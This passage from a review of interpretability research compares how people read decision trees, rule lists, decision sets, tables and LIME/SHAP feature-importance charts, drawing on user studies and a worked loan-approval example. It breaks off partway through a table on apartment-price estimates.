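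Weighting each leaf by its share of the cases instead makes *c*<sub>1</sub> the average number of questions per case, which is 2.5 for both trees. The animal tree is deeper, but 41 of the 101 animals in the data are mammals, which need only one question. Someone classifying many cases would find the two trees about equally quick to use, although the animal tree takes longer to learn as a whole.

With equal weights, *c*<sub>1</sub> had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings and *c*<sub>2</sub> had 0.90. When the weights were shares of cases, the correlation for *c*<sub>2</sub> rose to 0.94. Neither measure correlated more strongly with the ratings than the number of leaves did, though 11 trees are too few to distinguish 0.90 from 0.97. The weighted measures are useful in practice because a designer can give more weight to common or important cases, so that the algorithm puts them near the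 top of the tree.

### Longer paths and less experienced readers

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and analyzed the answers of 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that a formula turns into a probability) and a small neural network. People saw the tree as a flowchart and the other two models as worksheets on which they multiplied and added numbers, with a separate page for each layer of the network.

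Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no output for a given input, then said what the output would be after a small change to one feature. The researchers balanced the questions so that guessing would be right 50% of the time on both kinds of question.

| Model | Forward simulation | "What if" question | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 of 930 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
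| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Trees did best on both questions, and the result for networks on the "what if" question was not distinguishable from guessing. But 77% is well below the 97.6% in the animal survey, and guessing makes the gap look smaller than it is. If everyone who couldn't follow the tree guessed, only about 54% of participants followed it to the right leaf.

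The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the results to depth alone. Slack and colleagues named their features *a*, *b* and so on and gave them values such as −80, so readers had to compare abstract numbers rather than familiar features such as milk and feathers, which the animal survey used. Most participants in the animal survey found trees with meaningful names easier, with an average preference of 1.54 on a scale from −3 to 3. All its participants also had a background in computing.

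To compare different models, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to process an input. At each fork of a decision tree, the computer looks up a feature, checks whether it has reached a leaf and compares the feature with a cut-off. The leaf adds two more operations, so a path of depth *d* takes 3*d* + 2, or 17 at depth five and 32 at depth ten. Their example tree has leaves at both depths, and a moderate change in the input can move a case from one to the other. A reader answering a "what if" question may therefore have to follow a path twice as long as the original.

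For trees, the operation count is another way to measure path depth. Accuracy on trees fell in both tasks as the count rose, which is the clearest sign in either study that people misread longer paths more often. Accuracy showed no clear trend for logistic regressions or networks.

Slack and colleagues also suggest that people may struggle with models that take more than 100 operations, because participants consistently failed on the largest networks. This is weak evidence for a general limit and no evidence for a limit on trees. Only networks were that large, so the cause could be the type of model instead of the number of operations, as the researchers point out. Some operations are also harder than others. People can see at a glance whether −80 is below a cut-off, but most need a calculator to multiply −80 by −0.21, and some participants spent more than half an hour on a network. By the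 formula above, a tree would need a path of about 33 forks to reach 100 operations.

### Do people ever find larger trees easier?

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 50 students to compare pairs of models and say which was more understandable. The models were trees from three algorithms and rules from three others, and the students tended to prefer the trees. The study's main result on size was that students found more complex models less understandable on at least one of the two datasets, although other researchers have cited the study as evidence that larger models can be easier to understand.

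The contrary reading may have some merit, though. In the original design for their survey, also titled *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) suggest that the trees in the 2011 study were simple and that students probably rated them lower because the trees contradicted what they knew.

The animal survey partly tests this. Its four-leaf tree has no leaf for reptiles, amphibians or insects, so it classifies snakes and frogs as fish and insects as molluscs. All the participants would have known this was wrong, yet over 90% found the tree more comprehensible than one with ten leaves. So a clash with prior knowledge isn't enough to make people prefer the larger tree. But the survey's scale defined comprehensibility by how hard it would be to answer questions about the tree, and a tree can be easy to use even if it misclassifies animals. The students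 who judged "understandability" in 2011 may have interpreted the term differently.

Another possible explanation is that a very small tree leaves out what people want to know. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two surrogate trees for networks that classify mushrooms. One contains a single question, whether the mushroom has no odor. The other has an average path of 6.1 forks and shows which combinations of features lead to each prediction. The paper argues that the one-question tree is hardly any use for understanding the model, but it included no study of readers. In the wine experiment at Cardiff, students rated the deepest tree highest for understanding, although they were not measurably more accurate with it.

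So larger trees can seem more informative, but measures of performance don't show that they are easier to use. Besides the results above, a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, which compared trees with tables and rules, found that larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident.

### Depth limits that nobody has tested

Recent papers tend to set a maximum depth and assume that people can read the result. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) limits depth to three and describes this as enhancing interpretability. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* limits it to six, following earlier work on compact trees. A single path with six forks is within the range covered by the animal survey. But a tree of that depth can have 64 leaves, almost six times as many as the largest tree in the survey, and nobody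 in these experiments had to answer questions about a whole tree that large.

*Literati* (2026) also uses a maximum depth of six but lets each fork apply a step-shaped function to a feature instead of a single cut-off. On one dataset, a tree with 20 leaves matched the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40. The reader has fewer leaves but more to work out at each fork, and it would take an experiment with people to show whether this makes the tree easier to understand.

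In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error which actions to take, researchers rely even less on human tests. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measure how much time and memory a computer needs to run a model, partly because studies with people are expensive. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) builds on their size measures. It states that human-subject studies have consistently found trees more interpretable than networks, but for this it cites only a position paper by Freitas and a conceptual essay by Lipton. Lipton argues that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network.

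Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained a decision tree to imitate a network that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They gave 50 participants the tree and four game states each, and asked which action the tree would choose. In their worked example, the path has three forks: feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, so the tree chooses action 7. These features are unnamed values that another network computes from the screen, so a participant could follow the path correctly without knowing why the character moved. Since everyone saw the same tree, the experiment can't show how depth affects reading.

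That leaves a gap in the evidence where a designer has to choose between a short surrogate and a faithful one. The 70-leaf surrogate for the eleven-condition loan model has a fidelity of 80.9%, and a reader follows at most seven forks to reach its prediction for an applicant. If readers misread it at the 2.4% rate from the animal survey, they would predict the lender's decision correctly 79% of the time, compared with 69% from a perfect reading of the six-leaf tree. At the 23% rate that Slack and colleagues found, they would be right only 67% of the time, and would do better with the six-leaf tree if they misread it in less than about 6% of cases. Both error rates come from other trees. The animal survey included paths of seven forks, but only in trees with at most 11 leaves, and finding the right path among 70 may well be harder.

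## What makes a set of rules hard to use?

A decision tree sends every applicant down exactly one path, so it is clear which part applies. With separate rules, several may match the same applicant, or none may. Rule formats handle these cases differently, so they also differ in how much a reader must check besides the rule they are reading.

### Four formats for one loan policy

The original loan model approves applicants who meet at least two of three conditions. As a decision set, it has three approval rules that a reader can take in any order. In a rule list, also called a decision list, the rules come in a fixed order and the first one that matches decides. This list gives the same decisions:

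1. If the income is low and there is no steady job, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the record is clean, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the income is high and the job is steady, approve.

The lender refuses everyone else. The list has five conditions, one fewer than the set, but its second rule is wrong if read alone, because the lender refuses an applicant whose only merit is a clean record. The second rule applies only when the first does not, so its full meaning is "approve if the record is clean and the applicant has a high income or a steady job". To work this out, a reader must negate the first rule, which turns its "and" into an "or".

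The third rule also has hidden conditions, since it applies only to people with missed payments. These conditions make no difference here, because a high income and a steady job are enough whatever the person's payment record. *No silver bullet*, which examines how people could explain the predictions of trees, lists and sets by hand, requires a correct explanation to leave out conditions like these. But a reader has to compare the rule with the rest of the list to find out which conditions are unnecessary.

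A decision table has a column for every combination of conditions, so exactly one column applies to each applicant. The loan policy has eight combinations, and merging columns where the last condition makes no difference leaves six columns.

| Income | High | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Steady | None | None | Steady | Steady | None |
| Record | Any | Clean | Missed payments | Clean | Missed payments | Any |
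| Decision | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |

With eleven conditions, the same merging would leave 924 columns, as many as the exact tree has leaves. *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* (Mues, Huysmans and colleagues, 2004) compared how compactly tables and decision diagrams, which generalize trees, could represent rules extracted from neural networks.

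An oblique rule tests a weighted sum instead of one feature at a time. The eleven-condition policy fits into one such rule, which is easy to apply because every weight is 1. With weights such as −0.21, the reader has to do harder arithmetic. People in the experiment by Slack and colleagues made more mistakes with weighted sums than with trees, and a 2004 study by Hayete and Bienkowska found that people preferred trees without oblique tests.

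In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared how people used several formats for credit scoring. People were more accurate with tables than with the other formats, and preferred them. They did worse as the models grew, so the researchers proposed that models become impractical beyond a certain size. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim point out in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) that the link with size was weaker in parts of the study, and that the study did not report whether participants knew the subject. The advantage of tables may depend on the task, since Subramanian and colleagues found in 1992 that people preferred trees to tables for games.

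### Hidden conditions and conflicting rules

The loan list shows why rules further down a list can be harder to read. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) counts the length of a rule in a list as its own conditions plus all the conditions above it. By this measure the three loan rules have lengths of two, three and five, an average of 3.3, compared with two in the decision set. If each of *m* rules has *k* printed conditions, the average is *k*(*m* + 1)/2, which grows as the list gets longer, whereas in a set it stays at *k*. The measure suits readers who want to know what a rule means in general, whereas someone classifying a single applicant can stop at the first match.

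A decision set avoids hidden conditions only as long as the matching rules agree. Ana meets all three conditions, so she matches all three approval rules, and they all give the same outcome. But if the lender adds the rule "refuse if there are missed payments", Ben matches both that rule and the one that approves people with a high income and a steady job. To predict his outcome, a reader must know how the software chooses between conflicting rules.

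Lakkaraju and colleagues broke ties between rules by choosing the one with the higher F1 score on past data. This score combines how often a rule is right with how much of its class it covers, and readers can't work it out from the rule itself. If no rule matched, the model predicted the most common class. The model used one of these two fallbacks for 14% to 22% of cases, depending on the dataset.

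Their algorithm therefore favors rules that rarely overlap, and also rewards accuracy, brevity and having at least one rule for every class. On medical records covering six diseases, it produced 12 rules averaging 3.2 conditions. A standard method for building lists produced 11 rules averaging 8.5 conditions, including those in the rules above each one. But when the researchers stopped rewarding brevity, their algorithm's rules grew to 6.9 conditions on average, and the model's AUC, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 50, rose from 61.2 to 63.6.

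Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the two formats by giving 47 students on a data-mining course at Stanford either the set or the list learned from these records. Each student answered ten true-or-false questions about whether certain facts were enough to be sure that a patient had a disease. The students also described in their own words all the patients the model would diagnose with each of two diseases.

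| Task | Measure | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | Correct | 97% | 82% |
| True or false | Mean time | 28 s | 36 s |
| Description | Correct | 81% | 17% |
| Description | Mean time, if correct | 113 s | 397 s |
| Description | Mean words, if correct | 31 | 121 |

The gap was much wider for descriptions, where students had to combine several rules. Students given the list often forgot that a rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. Mistakes with the set included describing only one of a disease's rules or leaving out a condition.

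These errors support the idea that "otherwise" causes trouble, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Different algorithms produced the set and the list, so the two formats contained different rules. The list also had no rule for two of the six diseases. A fairer test would use one policy written in both formats, as with the loan rules above.

### The cost of lines, terms and chunks

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, used decision sets throughout and varied their complexity. They ran three experiments about recipes for imaginary aliens and the same three about medicines. A typical recipe rule was "calm or nodding and sunny → spices or vegetables and grains". An on-screen dictionary showed, for example, which foods counted as grains. Participants answered forward simulation, verification and counterfactual questions.

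In the first pair of experiments, the researchers varied how many lines the rules had and how many terms were in each output (the part after the arrow). They chose to vary the outputs because readers could scan the inputs for relevant words but had to read the outputs in full. In the second pair, they varied the number of cognitive chunks, which are groups of input conditions that recur in the rules. In some questions, they defined a chunk on a separate line and then used its name, while in others they wrote it out each time. In the third pair, they varied how often the relevant input conditions appeared. The table gives the estimated change in response time for correct answers.

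| Change to the rules | Range tested | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 lines | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more output term per line | 2 or 5 terms | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more cognitive chunk | 1 to 5 chunks | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Writing chunks out instead of naming them | Named or written out | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 2 to 5 appearances | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

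After correction for multiple tests, the number of chunks and the way they were presented had significant effects for both recipes and medicines. Repetition had no significant effect for either. The paper's text reports significant effects of lines and output terms only for recipes, but the p-values in its table show them only for medicines.

Going from one chunk to five added about 24 seconds, compared with 8 or 9 seconds for going from two lines to ten. Part of this difference comes from the design. According to the technical report by Lage and colleagues, participants needed every chunk to find the answer. They could skip lines that didn't apply, so an extra line often just added something to scan, while an extra chunk always added a step of reasoning. The study also used only one handwritten decision set for each combination of settings, so a peculiarity of one set could be mistaken for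 an effect of its size.

Giving a group of conditions a name slowed readers down, although Lage and colleagues had expected it to help by making the rules shorter. They suggest that the extra definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people may prefer working through one long line to combining two short ones.

It may also matter that each named chunk appeared only twice in the experiment's rules. Writing out a chunk of three conditions twice takes six items, while defining it once and using its name twice takes five, so the reader has one less item to read but has to look up a definition. If the same chunk appeared ten times, the comparison would be 30 items against 13. Familiar names might help too, because a loan officer doesn't have to look up "clean record". Lage and colleagues propose testing both possibilities, and they cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in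 which recognizable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

Because repetition had only a weak effect, Lage and colleagues suggest that designers worry less about it and more about length and new concepts. They equate repetition with the overlap that Lakkaraju and colleagues try to reduce, but rules can overlap without repeating terms. For example, "approve if income is high and the job is steady" and "refuse if there are missed payments" share no feature, yet both match Ben. The alien experiments tested whether repeated words slow down a search, so they don't show how readers cope with conflicting rules.

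None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, but counterfactual questions did. In the experiments on size, the odds of answering them correctly were about a quarter or less of the odds in forward simulation. Accuracy could therefore have fallen further as the rules grew more complex, but in these experiments the added complexity mainly slowed participants down.

The instructions encouraged this by putting accuracy ahead of speed. Pilot studies had shown that people under time pressure guessed and became much less accurate. The choice of participants probably mattered too. The analysis kept only 367 of the 900 people recruited, or 52 to 70 of the 150 in each experiment. Nearly all the others were excluded because they never got a full set of three practice questions right. The people most likely to misread long rules were therefore mostly absent from the results. Extra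 complexity might well lower accuracy among less practiced readers or under a deadline.

The participants' difficulty ratings mostly rose with response time. But participants received a fixed payment, so slow questions lowered their hourly pay and gave them a reason to rate those questions as harder. Ratings may therefore not be a good substitute for measurements, and they have a poor record in other studies.

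Reading the 462 exact rules for the eleven-condition loan model would take nearly eight minutes at one second per line, if that rate held far beyond the ten lines tested and readers didn't give up.

### Why longer rules can be more convincing

People can apply a rule correctly and still not believe it. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model "plausible" if users are likely to accept it, and they distinguish this from comprehensibility. For instance, a model that approves every applicant is very easy to apply but not very convincing.

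Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that a longer rule can be more plausible because it describes its subject more fully. A trunk is enough to distinguish an elephant from other animals, but a description that adds large ears, tusks and grey skin gives a better idea of what elephants are like. They cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred a model that showed weights for all the features.

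Knowledge of the subject may affect this preference. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that the students in Allahyari and Lavesson's 2011 study favored larger models on a dataset about labor, a subject they were expected to know, and smaller ones on a dataset about contact lenses.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this preference directly by showing online workers pairs of machine-learned rules, one short and one long, and asking which was more plausible. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible by its smell alone, while the long one used its gills, stalk, ring and spores. In most pairs, the two rules were about equally accurate on the data, and workers didn't have to check the facts. 258 people gave 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs. The table shows Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1 that is positive if people tended to prefer the longer rule.

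| Subject of the rules | Pairs | τ | τ with a test on the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 0.05 | – |
| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 | – |

People significantly preferred longer rules about mushrooms and cities and had no clear preference on the other subjects. The strongest result comes from only ten pairs. The analysis also counted each judgment separately, even though a worker could give several, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

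The last column comes from a second experiment, which tested whether misreading "and" explained the preference. In everyday language, "we invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who aren't colleagues. Someone who reads a rule this way thinks each added condition makes it cover more cases, when it actually covers fewer. New workers therefore had to pass test questions in which one rule combined conditions that could never hold together. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained significant for mushrooms.

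Misreading "and" may be one cause, but the test also removed careless workers. The share who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. These rates suggest that many people need help with the basic logic of a rule before its length becomes the main problem.

### Which reading biases have researchers tested on rules?

In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) list twenty biases that could distort how people read rules. Most of their evidence comes from psychology experiments on other tasks, and they call for studies on machine-learned rules.

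The conjunction fallacy is the best-known candidate for what makes a set of rules hard to use. In a 1983 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". The first option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

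Preferring a longer rule isn't necessarily the same mistake. In the loan model, applicants with a high income are approved in three of the four possible combinations, while those with a high income and a steady job are always approved. The longer rule covers fewer people but is more reliable for them. A reader commits the fallacy only if they think more people meet both conditions than meet one of them.

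Other proposed biases could affect how people judge long rules in different ways. If people average the probabilities of conditions instead of multiplying them, they may overestimate how often a long rule applies. For example, three independent conditions that each hold 80% of the time hold together only 51% of the time, but their average probability is 80%. However, adding a condition that seems only weakly related to the outcome may make a rule less convincing.

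Fürnkranz and colleagues tested one further bias on rules, paying too little attention to sample size. A rule's confidence is the share of matching cases in which it is right, and its support is the number or share of cases that back it. In one pair, the first rule predicted bad ratings for English-language films and was right for 518 of 995, or 52%. The second, longer rule covered only English-language films from 2010 and was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. With so few films, the second figure has a standard error of almost seven percentage points, so the one-point difference is not meaningful.

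When the researchers showed workers both measures for 32 pairs of film rules, the workers' preferences correlated with confidence (τ = 0.24) but not with support (τ = −0.08). Without these figures, their preferences had correlated with neither. Longer rules can fit small groups of cases more closely, so displaying confidence may make them look better than they are. Kliegr and colleagues recommend giving counts, such as "29 of 55 films", instead of percentages alone. However, the film experiment already displayed both, and people still paid little attention to support.

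### What people want a longer explanation to add

More recent work suggests that people respond to the kind of information added, not just the amount. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, studied explanations from a system that uses chains of logical rules to reach conclusions, such as that a ship is fishing illegally. They shortened these explanations by removing logical bookkeeping, the general rules that connect facts to conclusions, or background knowledge. They recruited 123 people online and included 111 in the analysis. Each participant rated six pairs of explanations for qualities such as detail, completeness and trustworthiness.

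Participants usually rated the more complex explanation higher, and in 10 of 18 comparisons the difference was significant on all five questions. But adding back the purely logical steps did not significantly raise ratings, and 65% of those who rated that comparison saw no additional information in the longer version. People also saw little value in obvious statements, such as that 35 degrees is more than 25. Many did appreciate the connecting rules, such as those explaining why certain conditions lead to fog. Five experts with a defence background responded similarly.

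Blom and colleagues measured satisfaction, not whether people made better decisions, and greater satisfaction doesn't always mean better decisions. Bussone and colleagues (2015) found that very detailed explanations from medical decision-support systems increased trust but also made people rely on the systems too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust. In a study with domain experts, *How do I fool you?* (2019) showed that misleading explanations can also manipulate how much people trust a black box.

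## What do people understand from feature importance when there are many features?

Rules give the conditions that decide a case, but readers of a feature attribution, usually drawn as a bar chart, have to work out what its scores imply about the model. With more features, the chart has more bars, and they are often shorter.

### How LIME and SHAP produce their scores

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, look at how a model behaves without some of its features. They differ in how they remove features, which behavior of the model they examine, and how they turn the results into scores. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the methods put other values in its place. For tables, LIME draws these values from a distribution, while SHAP averages the model's output over many possible values.

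Ana meets all three conditions of the original loan model. LIME fits its weighted sum to copies of her application in which some conditions fail. If each failed condition halves a copy's weight, her score for income is the weighted approval rate among copies that keep the high income (8/9) minus the rate among copies that lose it (4/9), or 4/9. Her SHAP scores are 1/6 each and add up to 1/2. The table also gives the scores for Ben, who has missed payments.

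| Applicant | Method | Income | Job | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | LIME | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Ana | SHAP | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Ben | LIME | 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.44 |
| Ben | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

The methods give the same signs here, but their bars mean different things. A LIME score is a slope, or how much the surrogate's prediction changes when a condition fails, while a SHAP score is a share of a fixed total.

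The bars show whether each feature raised or lowered one output, and roughly how strongly compared with the other features. They don't show how low an income has to be to count as low, or which features depend on each other. Neither chart shows what would happen if Ana lost her income. The lender would still approve her, because she would meet the other two conditions.

### Eleven short bars

Suppose Eva meets all eleven conditions of the larger loan model, which requires six of them. SHAP now divides the same total of 1/2 among eleven features, so each gets 0.045. If the lender shows only the top five bars to keep the chart readable, their values add up to 0.23, or 45% of the total.

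The five conditions together are strong evidence of approval. The lender approves anyone who meets them unless all six others fail, which has a probability of 1/64. Meeting the five therefore raises the chance of approval from 50% to 98.4%. A reader who adds their five bars to the base value would put it at only 73%.

The gap arises because a Shapley value averages early and late contributions. The first condition revealed adds 0.123 to the chance of approval. The sixth adds only 0.016, and the last five add nothing because the decision is already certain.

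LIME's scores shrink too. With the same weighting as before, each of Eva's conditions gets 0.14, compared with 0.44 for each of Ana's. If LIME is limited to five features, it has to choose them from eleven that are equally important. It generates its copies at random, so two runs could give Eva different lists of reasons.

### Measuring how spread out the scores are

The number of bars is a crude measure of size, since a chart with one long bar and ten tiny ones is easier to take in than one with eleven equal bars. Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, therefore measure complexity by entropy. If feature *i* has the score φ<sub>i</sub>, its share *p<sub>i</sub>* and the entropy *H* are

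$$p_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}, \qquad H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The entropy is zero when one feature has the whole score and highest, at ln *n*, when all *n* features have equal scores. It is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for Ana's three equal scores and ln 11 ≈ 2.40 for Eva's eleven. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the number of equal bars with the same entropy.

*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare explanations of a neural network that picks out important security alerts. Over 2,000 alerts, the mean entropy was 3.03 for LIME and 2.47 for SHAP. With natural logarithms, as in the original definition, these values correspond to about 21 and 12 equal bars. Both methods explained the same network, so the difference comes from the methods, not the model's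 complexity.

Entropy is an odd measure of difficulty, in part because it ignores the signs of the scores. Ben's chart gets a value of 1.05, slightly lower than Ana's, although his readers have to weigh a negative bar against two positive ones. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, normalizes entropy to compare inputs with different numbers of features. Normalizing usually means dividing by ln *n*, which gives both Ana's and Eva's charts the maximum of 1. The normalized value still reflects how evenly the scores are spread, but no longer how many there are to read.

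*DocXEval* also measures the share of features whose normalized score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, all of Ana's features would count and none of Eva's would, so Eva's chart would appear to be the simplest possible.

*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Martínez, 2020) proposes a measure called effective complexity that accounts for how features work together. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that must be held fixed to keep the expected error within a chosen limit while the other features vary. If the limit is zero, this number is two for Ana and six for Eva. If Eva's lender tolerates an error rate of 2%, hers falls to five. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) contrasts this measure, which either counts a feature or doesn't, with entropy, which depends on the size of every score.

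These measures describe the chart, and researchers usually assume that they relate to understanding. Kalakoti and colleagues explicitly assume that explanations with many features are hard to understand. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses entropy to score explanations of language models, on the grounds that people can process only a limited amount of information at once. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a reader does better with an entropy of 2.2 than with 2.5.

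### Identical bars for different models

Two models can have the same Shapley values for an input and still respond differently when it changes. Suppose a lender checks both the application form and a public register to see whether an applicant owns a home. One model averages the two answers, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The other is a fraud check that outputs 1 only if the answers agree.

| Form and register | Average | Fraud check |
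|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 1 | 1 |
| One yes, one no | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both no | 0 | 1 |

If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, both models have a base value of 1/2. For an applicant with two yes answers, each answer adds 1/4 to the average, whichever is revealed first. In the fraud check, the first answer revealed adds nothing, because the second is equally likely to match it or not. The second answer adds 1/2. Each answer comes second in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is also 1/4.

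The two bar charts are therefore identical. But if one answer changes to no, the average falls to 1/2 and the fraud check falls to 0. If both change, the average falls to 0 and the fraud check returns to 1. Nobody could predict these differences from the charts.

LIME does distinguish the two models. With the weighting used for Ana, both answers get 1/2 for the average and 1/3 for the fraud check. LIME's surrogate fits the average perfectly (R² = 1) but the fraud check badly (R² = 0.2), so a reader who sees the fit as well as the bars has some warning that something is wrong, but can't tell what.

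More of these hidden interactions are possible when a model has more features. Eleven features form 55 pairs, so a chart with one bar for each feature and each pair would have 66 bars.

### When features overlap

The examples so far treat features as independent, but in real data they often carry the same information. Suppose income and tax payments are always either both high or both low, each half the time, and a model approves people with a high income without using their tax payments. For an approved applicant, SHAP can give two different answers depending on how it replaces missing values.

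If SHAP replaces each feature independently, income gets 1/2 and tax gets 0. This matches what the model does, but some of the combinations SHAP averages over never occur, such as a high income with low taxes. If SHAP uses only values that fit the known features, each feature gets 1/4, because knowing either one determines the outcome.

Covert and colleagues argue that only this second approach is consistent with the standard rules of probability. It also gives a score to a feature that the model never reads. Nguyen and Martínez describe the choice as between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Someone auditing the lender for use of tax records would want the first, but they can't tell from the bars which one they are looking at.

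Overlapping features can also split importance between them, which lowers each one's score. If a model averages salary, bank deposits and tax payments, income appears as three short bars instead of one long one, and a top-five list may leave out all three. *DocXEval* adds up the scores within groups of features before it measures their complexity.

### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how the number of features affects readers. The final version, published in 2021, reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants worked with a linear model of New York apartment prices, which is a best case for feature importance because it has no interactions between features. They saw the model's coefficients, not LIME or SHAP scores.

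The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it predicted $1,015,000. The eight-feature model used the same numbers and added small adjustments for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices.

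In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the two-feature model, the eight-feature model or no model. The coefficients were visible to only some of those with a model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. After ten training examples, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict for a new apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the actual selling price. The researchers chose ten ordinary test apartments for which both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented.

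| Model shown | Mean error in guessing the model's prediction | Mean error in estimating the selling price |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| None | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the coefficients of two features predicted the model's output much better than the other groups did, as the researchers had expected. But people who saw all eight coefficients did worse than people who saw none. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but a second experiment with 750 new participants gave the same pattern. Prices in that experiment were a tenth as high, and the errors were $12,000, $26,000, $20,000 and $22,000, in the order of the table.

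The additional features were almost irrelevant to the task. Anyone who ignored six of the eight coefficients, calculated the price from bathrooms and square footage, and rounded it to the nearest $100,000 would have matched the model on all ten ordinary apartments. So the eight-feature group didn't need to do the extra arithmetic. They apparently failed because they either attempted the full calculation or gave up on it, since nothing on the screen showed which features they could safely ignore.

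Understanding the model better did not lead to better price estimates. All four groups with a model were clearly more accurate than the group without one, and they differed from each other by at most $16,000, about 1% of the average price. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although they said they had slightly more confidence in it.

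### Visible coefficients and large mistakes

The researchers used two more apartments to test whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. They invented one of them, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and valued the apartment at $1.5 million, which was clearly too much.

Participants who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who didn't. Their estimates averaged $1.48 million with two features and $1.38 million with eight, compared with $1.36 million and $1.25 million when the coefficients were hidden. Showing the coefficients had a statistically significant effect in each of the first two experiments, while the number of features had no significant effect in the first and only a marginal one in the second.

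This is surprising, because the coefficients show the cause of the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. Participants may also have stayed close to their earlier guess of the model's prediction, and that guess was higher if they had simulated the model well.

A third experiment, with 1,000 people, fits this explanation. Participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model, then revised their estimates after seeing the model's. The researchers found no significant difference in how far people moved toward the model's price between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. This time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

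The fourth experiment tested the explanation directly with 800 people and the two-feature model. Participants didn't have to guess the model's prediction, so they had no earlier guess to stay close to. Half of them saw a message in red saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table gives the average estimates for two such apartments.

| Apartment | Model's price | Visible, no message | Hidden, no message | Visible, message | Hidden, message |
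|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1.5m | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1.1m | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

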